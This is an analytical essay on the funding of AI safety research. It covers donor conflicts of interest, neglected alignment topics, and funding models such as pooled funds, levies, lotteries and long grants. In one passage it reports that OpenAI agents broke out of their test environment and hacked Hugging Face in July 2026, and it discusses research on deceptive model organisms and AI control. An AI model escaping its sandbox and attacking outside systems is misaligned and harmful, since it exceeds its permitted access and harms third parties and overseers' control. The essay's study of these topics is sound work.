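FTX's bankruptcy could serve as a rough experiment. Payments made in the three months before the filing were the most exposed to demands for repayment, so a team paid in late August faced more risk than a similar team paid in July. Researchers could compare what teams paid before and after the three-month cutoff worked on a year later. The comparison would be imperfect because the number of teams is small and lawyers for FTX's creditors could pursue some earlier payments too.

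After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding. This probably allowed some projects to continue, but it also made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, its largest donor. A team that had chosen its research questions to suit FTX now had to explain them to a different funder.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, and it became an early centre for research on the dangers of advanced AI. It closed on 16 April 2024, but not for lack of willing donors. In 2018 Open Philanthropy had recommended up to £13.4m for the institute over three years, much of it conditional on hiring.

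According to the institute's closing statement, its host, the Faculty of Philosophy, froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Oxford gave no detailed public explanation, so the account of the dispute comes mainly from the institute. It is clear enough, though, that the faculty stopped the institute from raising money, rather than closing it because the money had run out.

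An organisation can therefore hold control rights over research that it neither pays for nor chooses. A host university employs the staff, and a grant is of little use to an institute that is not allowed to hire. Part of the institute's agenda survived because its Centre for the Governance of AI became an independent non-profit in 2021, three years before the institute closed. Subjects whose researchers had no similar way to leave were more at risk.

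The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. It had made 100 to 200 small grants a year until 2024, many to people working alone, but only 20 in 2025. According to Manifund, its departing managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now makes many of the field's smallest grants. It had made nearly 1,300 by November 2026, averaging about $7,000 each. Coefficient Giving, a large donor, is one of BlueDot's main backers, so these small grants still depend partly on its money.

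### The companies' joint fund

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The fund had a little over $10m, some of it from philanthropists. Its main purpose was to develop better ways to evaluate models and to find their faults by attacking them. AI companies have to run such tests before they release a product, so the topic suited the sponsors, but governments and the public needed the same methods.

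The fund's main safeguard was an outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, which separated applicants from the companies. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, the companies' own association, took over the fund. Applicants thus lost that separation, although no one had proposed to weaken it. There is no evidence that the Forum then chose different projects.

According to Manifund, the fund distributed most of its money in 2024 and 2025, named its last grantees in December 2025 and now appears to be winding down. The remainder will support "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". This suggests a shift towards short, practical work, but it could also be because the fund has too little money left to begin a broad programme.

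The companies have not refilled their joint fund, although they could easily afford to. Anthropic raised more than $80bn when it listed its shares in November 2026, about 8,000 times the fund's original size. The fund had roughly $5m a year to spend over its first two years, while Coefficient Giving committed $351m in 2025, so joint company money had little chance to redirect the field through grants. Companies have much more influence through their own teams and their control of access to models.

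Company funding can also serve a commercial interest without affecting the research question. Mercor, which supplies training data and expert labour to AI developers, committed $5m to safety research in September 2026. Applicants can propose work on misalignment, oversight and several other topics, but start-ups qualify only if they "do not sell AI training data", which rules out Mercor's competitors.

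### Facebook's institute in Munich

In January 2019 Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5m over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. The university said the institute would be independent and that Facebook had attached no further conditions. Critics doubted that a company under attack over privacy should pay for an ethics institute.

According to German press reports, Facebook's contract with the Technical University of Munich provided for funding the university's AI ethics institute in yearly instalments, which Facebook could stop. The university also needed Facebook's consent to replace the institute's director, Christoph Lütge. If so, the five-year gift worked more like a series of one-year grants. Facebook could influence the research without choosing projects, because Lütge, who chose them, knew that the next $1.5m was not certain.

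The institute's early projects covered the ethics of self-driving cars, software that advises on medical ethics, and waves of outrage on social media. Only the outrage project bears directly on Facebook's business. It studied user behaviour, a topic where Bak-Coleman and colleagues found company ties over-represented, but it also looked for ways to limit the damage. One project is far too little to show that Facebook steered the research. A technical university in a city with a large car industry would probably have studied self-driving cars whoever funded the work.

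The five-year sponsorship ended in 2024, and the institute was still publishing research in 2025, though its questions may have changed, as with the American engineering centres. Ethics research is also cheap because it needs few computers and no access to secret models. A laboratory that studies the most advanced systems would find it harder to continue without its company sponsor.

### Who pays the evaluators

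Large donors now have close ties to the companies whose systems their grantees study. Some critics see this as capture, in which watchdogs come to serve the interests they should be watching. Defenders answer that nobody else would have paid for most of this work.

Donors to AI safety have clear ties to AI companies. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, and Moskovitz attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that the couple moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a non-profit in early 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy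 to Anthropic later that year to help design the character of its model, Claude. Michael Belinsky, who ran the AI safety programme at the foundation Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026.

The same money supports investigations of the companies. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in researchers from two non-profits, Redwood Research and METR, who spent six days at its offices. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* notes that Redwood's grant came from Coefficient Giving.

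Redwood's donor had financial ties to Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, so any bias from the money should have made the investigators harsher on OpenAI. This weakens the case as an example of capture. OpenAI's power to choose the investigators and admit them to its offices is the more obvious threat to their independence, and different philanthropic funding would not remove it. An investigation of Anthropic by a group with the same donor would be a much harder test of independence.

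The financial ties are about to grow. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112bn at the listing price. Many employees also plan to give, but most of their shares are locked up until spring 2027. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* predicts that Coefficient Giving, a favourite of Anthropic's executives, will be one of the two main channels for the new AI money.

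Most of that money will go to other causes, but a small part would be enough to change the field. If the founders gave away a tenth of the $112bn each year, and 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $560m a year. That would be 23% of its philanthropic funding when added to the 2026 total.

The prospect of new donations may already be affecting research agendas. Coefficient Giving is expanding partly so that organisations will be ready for a wave of new donors. A group that expects to seek money from Anthropic's staff next year has a reason to be careful about what it publishes this year. Nobody has documented a case of this, and it would be hard to document because it would involve a decision not to write a report.

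Another problem, according to TNW, is that the budget for outside scrutiny now rises and falls with the share prices of AI companies. One widely used estimate, by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, puts the philanthropic assets tied to OpenAI and Anthropic at $370bn, enough for $37bn a year at a payout of 10%. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the companies lost 80% of their value within two years. At the same payout, annual giving would fall from $37bn to $7.4bn. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI, in which case the older donors would be short of money at the same time. The field has already seen one donor's assets collapse, in the case of FTX. One of Chen's commenters replies that money for safety would matter less in a world where AI had stalled.

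The defenders can document some safeguards. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would give any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), neither the donor nor Good Ventures will by default keep a financial interest in companies they fund. The rule deals with a real conflict, since a donor that owned part of an AI company would gain from weak regulation. But it covers only the donor's own investments from now on, not the couple's earlier stake in Anthropic or gifts from people whose fortunes are in Anthropic shares.

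The donors have also funded and said things that AI companies would not welcome. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Moskovitz said on the day of Anthropic's listing that it and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". Financial ties therefore do not always lead to silence. But donors can easily make public statements, so their grants would be more useful evidence. Researchers could compare how quickly funding has grown for groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies and for groups whose work informs the companies' voluntary policies.

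Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, defends the arrangement. He told Semafor that government will not move as fast as philanthropy and, of the companies, that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". The history of where the money came from mostly supports him. The July 2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing fame had brought in little money from new donors.

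That argument is weaker now than it was a few years ago. The British government now funds a large institute, and the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50m to AI safety in September 2026. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, accepts none from major AI companies or their employees and still plans to distribute about $100m this year. Its grants focus on Europe and Asia, and on building capacity and international cooperation, so they could not readily replace an alignment laboratory's funding. Astralis does show that a funder can refuse the companies' money and still raise a substantial sum, though that sum is only about 5% of the expected total for 2026.

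## Which alignment research is neglected

Alignment research is neglected when it receives much less money and labour than its expected value would justify. Philanthropic donors may give about $1.85bn to AI safety in 2026, but that total doesn't show whether any important alignment question is short of researchers. To find neglected topics, a funder needs to know how much effort each topic gets now and how much good more effort would do. Funding, researcher numbers and paper counts are rough measures of effort. Value is harder to measure, so the usual substitute is to ask experts for their priorities and compare their answers with the work people do.

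### How the measures can disagree

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a researcher who lost a grant and could not run a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Another interviewee said computational work costs less than $1,000 a paper, a figure that almost certainly excludes salaries. Suppose that, at these prices, funders spend $3m on experiments with people who supervise AI systems and $300,000 on automated tests. The experiments would yield 10 papers and the automated tests about 300. A count of papers would make the experiments look neglected, whereas a comparison of spending would point to the automated tests.

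Neither measure shows which topic deserves more funding. Suppose a small topic gets $100,000 a year, and another $1m would have a 1% chance of producing a method worth $50m. The expected gain is $500,000, half the cost. A large topic already gets $50m a year, but another $1m would have a 5% chance of producing a method worth $100m, an expected gain of $5m. The large topic is the neglected one, even though it already gets 500 times as much money.

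Agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation mathematically, may have stayed small for a reason, rather than because researchers overlooked it. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, historically one of its main proponents, moved away from it after becoming pessimistic that it would produce significant results in time. The institute's pessimism may have been mistaken.

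### Counts of papers and staff

Estimates of the field's size depend on how safety research is defined. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or about 1,290 papers that year. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) counted more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025 at an overlapping set of conferences. *Whose Safety?* gave each paper a single label and had separate labels for ethics and reliability, which probably explains much of the difference.

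Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the most detailed recent count by topic. Arb searched papers, forum posts and a year of Twitter for technical work meant to stop future AI systems from causing large unintended harm, and kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links. The table counts the outputs from December 2024 to November 2025 that the review lists under each topic. Some outputs appear under more than one topic, so the total is higher than 700.

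| Kind of work | Listed outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping and controlling models' behaviour | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability (studying how models work inside) | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations, including attacks on models | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of many AIs, and whose values to follow | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or align other AI | 25 | 3% |
| Designs meant to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

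Attacks on current models account for 57 outputs, nearly as many as all the theory. But Arb, which Coefficient Giving paid to do the review, spent only about two hours on each topic and admits that the review mostly captures work "you can write a paper on already". Early theoretical work often can't be written up yet, so the table probably understates it. One reader also reported that the entry on "neglected approaches" listed invented titles, apparently generated by a language model.

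Counting papers misses most of AI companies' effort on alignment, much of which goes straight into products. Arb estimates that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at AI companies, work on "iterative alignment", which improves a model by repeatedly adjusting it in response to its outputs. The review lists 18 outputs from this work, or about 28 people per output. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* estimates that 2 to 20 staff work on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and the main review lists four outputs, or at most five people per output.

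Arb also sorted research agendas by the problem they might solve. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that address the difficulty of keeping a system willing to accept correction or shutdown. The second problem could be neglected, though one of the six agendas may have more people working on it than several of the 24.

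### What experts would fund

Experts have written many lists of priorities, such as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, but a funder with a limited budget needs a ranking. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, made one at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical topics, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Each expert chose the areas they knew and scored topics from 1 to 5 on two questions:

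- **Importance:** would solving the topic's main problems significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10bn of damage?
- **Tractability:** would another $10m over two years bring significant, measurable progress?

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score out of 25. Predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25), followed by tests for dangerous abilities and for deception. Research on how deep learning works ranked lowest. The study of how training moves through the space of possible models came last, in 76th place, with a score of about 4.7. The topic just above it was why optimisers favour some solutions over others, which is close to the question Silverstein and Ganguli are studying with an Alignment Project grant.

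These scores come from very few people. Only three experts rated the top topic's importance, and it would have fallen to sixth if one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5. O'Brien and colleagues also left out 29 topics with too few ratings, including every topic in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. The survey therefore provides no evidence on whether those topics are neglected.

The two-year horizon also puts slow research at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Research on finding out what a model knows but does not say, for example, ranked 39th for promise but would be joint 19th on importance alone. The horizon does not explain the low scores for deep learning theory, however, because the three experts who rated those topics also thought them fairly unimportant. They had chosen this area as one they knew, so they had more reason to overrate it than to underrate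 it. Still, three people are too few to justify closing a line of basic research.

I think research on interactions between many AI systems shows the clearest gap between priorities and effort in the recent counts. All its topics ranked in the survey's top 30, though at most seven experts rated each one. Arb's review lists 24 outputs on aligning multiple AIs, about 3% of the total. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a researcher's blog post, also calls for alignment to move beyond a single model in an isolated conversation. Evaluations dominate the top of the survey, but they are less neglected because they already make up about a quarter of the outputs in Arb's review.

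### What companies study

If AI companies will study a topic anyway, a donor can spend its money elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. Better use of human feedback accounted for 39%, and the main branch of interpretability for 24%. Two papers covered designs meant to be safe from the start. One covered "model organisms", simple models that researchers make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to study them. None covered interactions between AI systems, or how to control an AI that may be misaligned.

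Because companies do not publish all their research, Delaney and colleagues also asked how work on each topic would help a company's reputation, regulatory compliance or products. For example, training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful, so companies had good reason to invest in it. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more work on control if outsiders showed that it was promising. They expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safe-by-design systems to remain neglected. A year later, Arb's review listed 22 outputs on control, but that count includes every kind of organisation, not just companies.

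Chesterman and Loy write that companies concentrate on alignment and testing before a model's release, and are less likely to support research on problems that arise afterward, such as bias. They cite *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. A language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half a paper.

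Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for keywords linked to risky uses. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The gap varies a good deal by topic:

| Topic | Company papers | Share of company total | University papers | Share of university total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
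| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| False statements and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |

Companies published relatively more than universities on false statements and coding errors, which paying customers notice. They published much less on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. That pattern fits commercial incentives better than a general reluctance to study problems after release.

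The evidence is weaker for alignment itself. Companies and universities hardly differ on flattery and persuasion, the topics in the table closest to alignment. Companies also gave safety and reliability a larger share of their generative AI papers than universities did, 16% against 12%. By these figures, companies don't neglect alignment, though they may neglect the problems that appear only when systems are in use.

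### Why some alignment research is neglected

Companies have little reason to fund research with no near-term use, such as work on alternatives to current AI designs, while current designs keep improving. Systems with proofs of safety may also be less capable at first. One question in this area is whether a developer with an accurate model of a power grid could prove that an AI running it will never cut off a hospital. Delaney and colleagues note that a British government agency put £59m into research on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Arb lists only five outputs on that subject in 2025, so a funder who looked only at papers would greatly underestimate its funding.

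**Need for access to frontier models.** Some questions require a company's most advanced models, or its records of how people use them. For example, outside tests can suggest whether AI agents take more unauthorised actions as their tasks get longer, but only the company has the logs from real use. According to Strauss and colleagues, companies also keep reports of safety incidents and the data they use to adjust their models. More grant money would not help unless a company opened its records, and those records might reveal faults that expose it to lawsuits.

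Some alignment research could produce results that its sponsors would not welcome. Model organisms, for example, can produce clear evidence that a kind of AI system may deceive people. Delaney and colleagues point out that such evidence could lead to new regulation and make a company more likely to be found negligent if it knew of a danger and an accident followed. It would be even less welcome to ask whether training a chatbot to keep people talking makes it more willing to deceive them. None of the papers that Strauss and colleagues found on AI's influence over behaviour dealt with addiction or people's relationships with chatbots, and Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that addiction is an overlooked risk.

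Sponsors' interests cannot be the whole explanation, because university researchers had not studied addiction in that sample either. Companies sometimes act against these incentives. Anthropic researchers pioneered work on model organisms, and 14 experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey rated the topic's importance at 4.07 on average. By 2025 Arb listed 17 outputs on the closely related question of how training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave generally.

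One neglected area, which has no established academic field, is the study of how people judge AI. Alignment often depends on these judgments, but few alignment researchers are trained to run experiments on people. One useful experiment would test whether people can tell a sound argument from a persuasive false one when two AIs debate a subject the people don't understand. Some proposals for supervising advanced AI rely on people being able to do this. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics.

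Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about what prevents more research with human participants. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time scored 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. Worries about career damage averaged only 0.9, but some junior researchers described supervisors who opposed the work. One doctoral student planned to include such studies in a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. Technical researchers valued research with human participants less than social scientists did, and collaborated less across disciplines.

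Most of the participants came through one conference on safe and ethical AI, and those who agreed to an interview probably already favoured research with people, so the survey may understate resistance to it. Bo and colleagues also suggest that technical wording in calls for proposals discourages such research, citing the Alignment Project as an example. But that project's agenda included cognitive science, so wording alone may not be the obstacle.

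The researchers who could run these experiments often belong to a separate community. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured 83.1% homophily in the safety and ethics literatures, meaning most links stay within one of the two fields. So few authors connect the fields that losing a small number of them would separate the fields much further.

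### Whether AI has made theory cheaper

AI systems can now prove major theorems, which could lower the cost of theoretical alignment work. Nobody seems to have measured whether it has. The saving depends on how much of the work is proving theorems. Researchers working on guaranteed safety have to specify what "safe" means before they can prove that a system meets the specification, and agent foundations is largely a search for the right definitions.

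A £100,000 theory project that spends £60,000 on definitions and £40,000 on proofs would still cost £64,000 if AI cut the cost of the proofs by 90%. The saving would be larger if AI also helped with the definitions, but somebody would have to judge whether they captured what people mean by safety.

Chesterman and Loy report a related worry about mathematics, where the value of solving a hard problem lies mainly in the understanding and methods people gain along the way. A machine's proof might not provide that benefit. I think this matters less for some alignment results. A proof that a monitoring system will catch sabotage would be useful even if it taught mathematicians nothing, provided its assumptions held for real models. The worry matters more for basic research on why training produces the models it does, where funders are paying mostly for understanding.

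The survey's tractability scores would be out of date if proofs became easier to produce. The experts surveyed gave formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check AI systems, 3.82 for importance and 3.09 for tractability. If its tractability score rose to 4 and nothing else changed, it would move from 54th place to 27th. The lowest-ranked topic in deep learning theory scored only 2 for importance, so even a perfect tractability score would raise it no higher than 64th.

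AI also writes code and runs experiments, so empirical work may be getting cheaper too. If theory and experiments both cost half as much, a funder could afford twice as much of each but would have no new reason to move money from experiments to theory.

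## How the possible funding arrangements compare

Once a funder has found a neglected topic, it must decide how to pay for the research. The main arrangements differ in who chooses the projects, how long the money lasts, what happens when it ends, how much influence the payers keep, and whether researchers get the models and computing power they need. A funder can combine arrangements, for instance by using a levy to pay for long grants.

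| Arrangement | Project choice | Length | Continuity | Independence | Models and computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund with independent selection | A committee outside the sponsors' control | Varies by fund | Good if no sponsor dominates | Strong on results, weaker on priorities | Can buy computing power but not access |
| Compulsory levy | Usually a public funder | As long as the law lasts, though grants may be short | Good for the fund, uncertain for researchers | Payers cannot withdraw but can still lobby | Can buy computing power but not access |
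| Partial lottery | Reviewers set a minimum standard, then chance decides | Any | Poor if renewals also depend on luck | Strong after the first check | Depends on the size of the grant |
| Long grant | Usually the researcher or director | Five years or more | Good until the end date | Strong between reviews | Can buy computing power but not access |
| Staggered terms with a bridge | Depends on each sponsor | Several overlapping terms | Good | No sponsor can stop everything at once | Can buy computing power but not access |
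| Direct company grant | The company, or a researcher it approves | Up to the company | Poor | Weak | Best, but on the company's terms |

### Pooled funds and the Health Effects Institute

In a pooled fund, a separate body awards the grants, so a sponsor has no direct way to reward a researcher for a welcome result. The Health Effects Institute in Massachusetts has worked roughly like this since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's vehicle makers pay it to study how air pollution affects health.

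In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022), HEI's former president, Greenbaum, traces the institute to a 1977 legal requirement that vehicle makers test the health effects of emissions. The EPA and the companies distrusted each other, and each side produced science to defend its position. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives eventually agreed to pay jointly for research that both would trust.

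The sponsors agree on HEI's board, but the board appoints two scientific committees without the sponsors' approval. The research committee chooses studies through open competition. A separate review committee examines every finished study and publishes a commentary with the results, whatever they are. HEI takes no position on policy, because if it did, people might suspect it of shaping later findings to support that position.

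The best evidence for this design is a result that must have been unwelcome to vehicle makers. In 1997 the United States set air pollution standards based on studies that linked fine particles to early death. Industry groups and lawmakers questioned the studies, so the Health Effects Institute (HEI) arranged an independent reanalysis with access to all the data. According to HEI (2025), the reanalysis confirmed the original findings in 2000. More recently, a team funded by HEI found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies. Both examples come from HEI, which has a strong incentive to publicise studies that make it look independent.

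HEI's rules protect its findings from sponsors' influence better than they protect its choice of research questions. Sponsors help set priorities in a five-year plan, and the EPA's current grant pays for research on needs "identified by HEI's public and private sponsors", according to HigherGov, a database of federal awards. An AI safety fund with the same rules could report honestly on every study of chatbot safeguards but never commission a study of whether chatbots that keep people talking also deceive them.

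Peer review could not protect the research agenda at the tobacco-funded Center for Indoor Air Research because somebody had already decided which questions the reviewers would see. Lisa Bero, who studies commercial influence on health research, described the centre at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Five tobacco companies paid for the centre, which funded some projects with peer review and others without. None of the peer-reviewed projects focused on second-hand smoke, and they instead examined subjects such as fumes from carpets and whether office plants improve the air. The studies of second-hand smoke were funded without peer review, and people used them in court cases.

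A pooled fund also needs its sponsors' contributions to stay roughly balanced. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes such a balance as typical. In the year to June 2025, industry gave HEI about $5.3m, the same as the year before, but the EPA's core grant fell from $4.3m to $2.2m while its contracts for energy research rose from $2.4m to $5.1m. The EPA therefore gave more in total, but much more of it was for one subject. HEI's accounts don't explain the change, which could be partly due to the timing of payments. HEI ran deficits in both years, and its net assets fell from $10.6m to $5.9m.

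The EPA has since awarded HEI $15m for September 2025 to August 2030, an average of $3m a year, which is more than the 2025 figure but less than the 2024 figure. HEI expects the money to support 20 to 40 studies. The award's goals include "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs". HEI's design relies on the government and the companies wanting different things, so it offers less protection when they want the same thing. An AI safety fund could have this problem if its government sponsor also wanted to help the country's AI companies grow.

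Coefficient Giving, AI safety's largest donor, has some experience of this arrangement because it supports HEI's global work. But HEI's researchers can measure the exhaust of a car that anybody can buy, whereas some alignment researchers need access to an unreleased model or a company's private records. A fund could require its company sponsors to provide that access, but the companies would still control what they handed over.

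### Britain's gambling levy

A levy legally requires companies to pay, so they cannot threaten to stop when they dislike the research. Britain introduced one for gambling companies in April 2025. Researchers had previously applied for funding from charities such as GambleAware, which relied on the companies' voluntary donations. Licensed operators now pay up to 1.1% of profits, according to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025).

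The levy raised just under £120m in its first year, more than the £90m to £100m expected. According to a ministerial statement that Murray (2025) repeated in Parliament, 50% goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. Most of the research share goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. UKRI plans to spend £20m to £25m a year from 2025 to 2030, and may extend the programme. Companies that pay the levy cannot receive or host its grants.

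Gambling companies lost control of the money, but critics thought they still influenced the research questions. UKRI's first large funding call, for a £10m research centre, required partnerships with organisations outside universities and listed industry as one option. Will Prochaska, who campaigns against gambling advertisements, told Times Higher Education that the research themes and the original conflict-of-interest policy could have come from the gambling industry. UKRI revised the details seven times. It said that "industry" had meant any commercial business, and that it would allow work with gambling companies only where this was essential to the project.

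The old donations had also shaped the field. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist who had called for a levy in 2014, said that researchers who had taken industry money should generally wait five years before applying. John McAlaney, a psychologist, replied that he could hardly think of a gambling researcher who had never received GambleAware funding. A new source of money cannot quickly undo the old source's influence on who works in a field if the old source funded nearly everyone with experience. An AI levy would probably face the same difficulty, because many experienced safety researchers have worked for AI companies.

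By August 2026 UKRI's programme listed 32 rapid evidence reviews. Only about four titles clearly refer to the gambling industry's marketing, sponsorship or commercial role, or to policies for the whole population. Many of the others concern particular groups of gamblers or personal factors such as sleep. This is roughly the emphasis critics feared, though titles are a crude guide and UKRI also funds projects on licensing and the structural causes of harm.

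The levy gives the fund a steady income but does not give researchers secure jobs. The University of Glasgow's *UKRI Gambling Harms Centre* describes a network launched in May 2026, with an evidence centre and 19 partnerships. One partnership received £150,000 for a year to prepare a bid for a four-year, £5m project, according to the University of St Andrews' *Funding awarded for new national research programme on gambling harms*. If all 19 won projects of that size, the cost would be £95m, about as much as UKRI expects to spend on the whole programme in five years. Most partnerships will presumably lose after their staff have spent a year preparing a bid.

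Income from a gambling levy also rises and falls with the industry, so research that helps people gamble less will reduce the money available for research. An AI levy would have a similar weakness, but its income would depend on sales or profits and might be steadier than donations of AI company shares. It would not give researchers access to the companies' models unless the law also required that.

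### Lotteries in practice

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject proposals that fall below a minimum standard, and the funder picks winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using one in 2013. The draw prevents reviewers from favouring familiar work among the proposals that pass, and applicants have less reason to guess what the funder likes.

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and can support ten. Forty are good enough, and 12 of those are theoretical. If the reviewers rank all the proposals and put only one theoretical project in the top ten, theory gets one grant. A draw among the 40 would give it an average of

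10 × 12/40 = 3 grants.

But suppose the reviewers distrust theory so much that they reject eight of the 12 theoretical proposals at the first check. Four then remain in a draw of 32, so the expected number of grants for theory is 10 × 4/32 = 1.25. The lottery hardly helps, because the reviewers' preferences decide which proposals enter it. The Alignment Project rejected most applicants before the shortlist, so a draw among the shortlisted proposals would not have helped them.

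The case for lotteries as a defence against sponsors' influence rests on simulations such as Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's, in which random grants offset a biased sponsor's choices. The existence of New Zealand's scheme shows that a public funder can run a lottery, but not whether the lottery changed what people study.

Lotteries are much better suited to first grants than to renewals. If each group had a 50% chance at each of three renewals, only one in eight would keep its funding through all three, and those groups would be no better than the rest.

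### Long grants and the case against them

A long grant gives researchers time to try things that fail before they are evaluated. The Howard Hughes investigators outperformed similar scientists only after four or five years, though their extra money and freedom may explain part of the difference. Institutes can have long grants too, but the American engineering centres' basic research was still at risk when their grants ended.

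A funder can commit to long-term support without fixing the research topic. Howard Hughes lets its investigators change direction, and HEI rewrites its research plan every five years. This flexibility helps answer one objection to long grants, which is that priorities in AI change fast. If Open Philanthropy had made ten-year grants under its 2023 call for benchmarks, it would have committed institutes to a subject that it soon saw as one of many. A two-year grant with detailed milestones can be more rigid while it lasts than a ten-year grant that leaves the choice of research to the director.

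Long grants can also keep weak groups going. Suppose a funder promises ten groups £1m a year each for ten years, and after two years it is clear that three of them are no good. Without a way to stop, the funder spends another

3 × 8 × £1m = £24m

on them, nearly a quarter of its budget. A review at the end of year five would reduce that to 3 × 3 × £1m = £9m. Howard Hughes does drop some investigators at each review, so long support can still have an exit. The difficulty is that a slow theory project and a weak one may look the same in year five. An early review saves more money but makes that mistake more likely.

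The hardest objection to answer is that AI may soon do the research itself. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. If so, human research is most valuable in the next year or two, and a funder should spend its money soon.

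A funder with £6m can pay for two years of work at £3m a year or six years at £1m a year. If AI replaces human researchers after two years, the fast plan will have bought £6m of human work while it still mattered, and the slow plan only £2m. If AI takes longer, the fast plan leaves the institute with no money in its third year, just when its theorists might be making progress. The choice also depends on whether the institute can find three times as many good people straight away.

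The institute could spend the £4m left under the slow plan on computing power to run AI researchers, if the grant allowed it. It would still need people to choose the questions, define what counts as safe and judge the answers. A funder worried about timing could therefore offer a long grant and let the director move money from salaries to computing power.

This reply works for support to an institute, but less well for a doctoral studentship or for a theorist whose project needs ten years. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, neither of these last two is a good way to reduce risk in the late 2020s. They deserve some funding in case the forecast is wrong, but not most of a budget.

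### Staggered terms and bridge funding

With staggered terms, an institute's grants end in different years. Bridge funding supports the institute for a limited time after a main grant ends, so that staff can finish projects or look for another sponsor. Neither arrangement requires a funder to promise money for decades.

The evidence for staggering grant renewals is indirect but fairly good. Tham and colleagues found that funding gaps did no harm in laboratories with several grants, and Babina and colleagues found that the researchers who turned to patenting were those closest to renewal. Neither study tested staggering planned by a funder.

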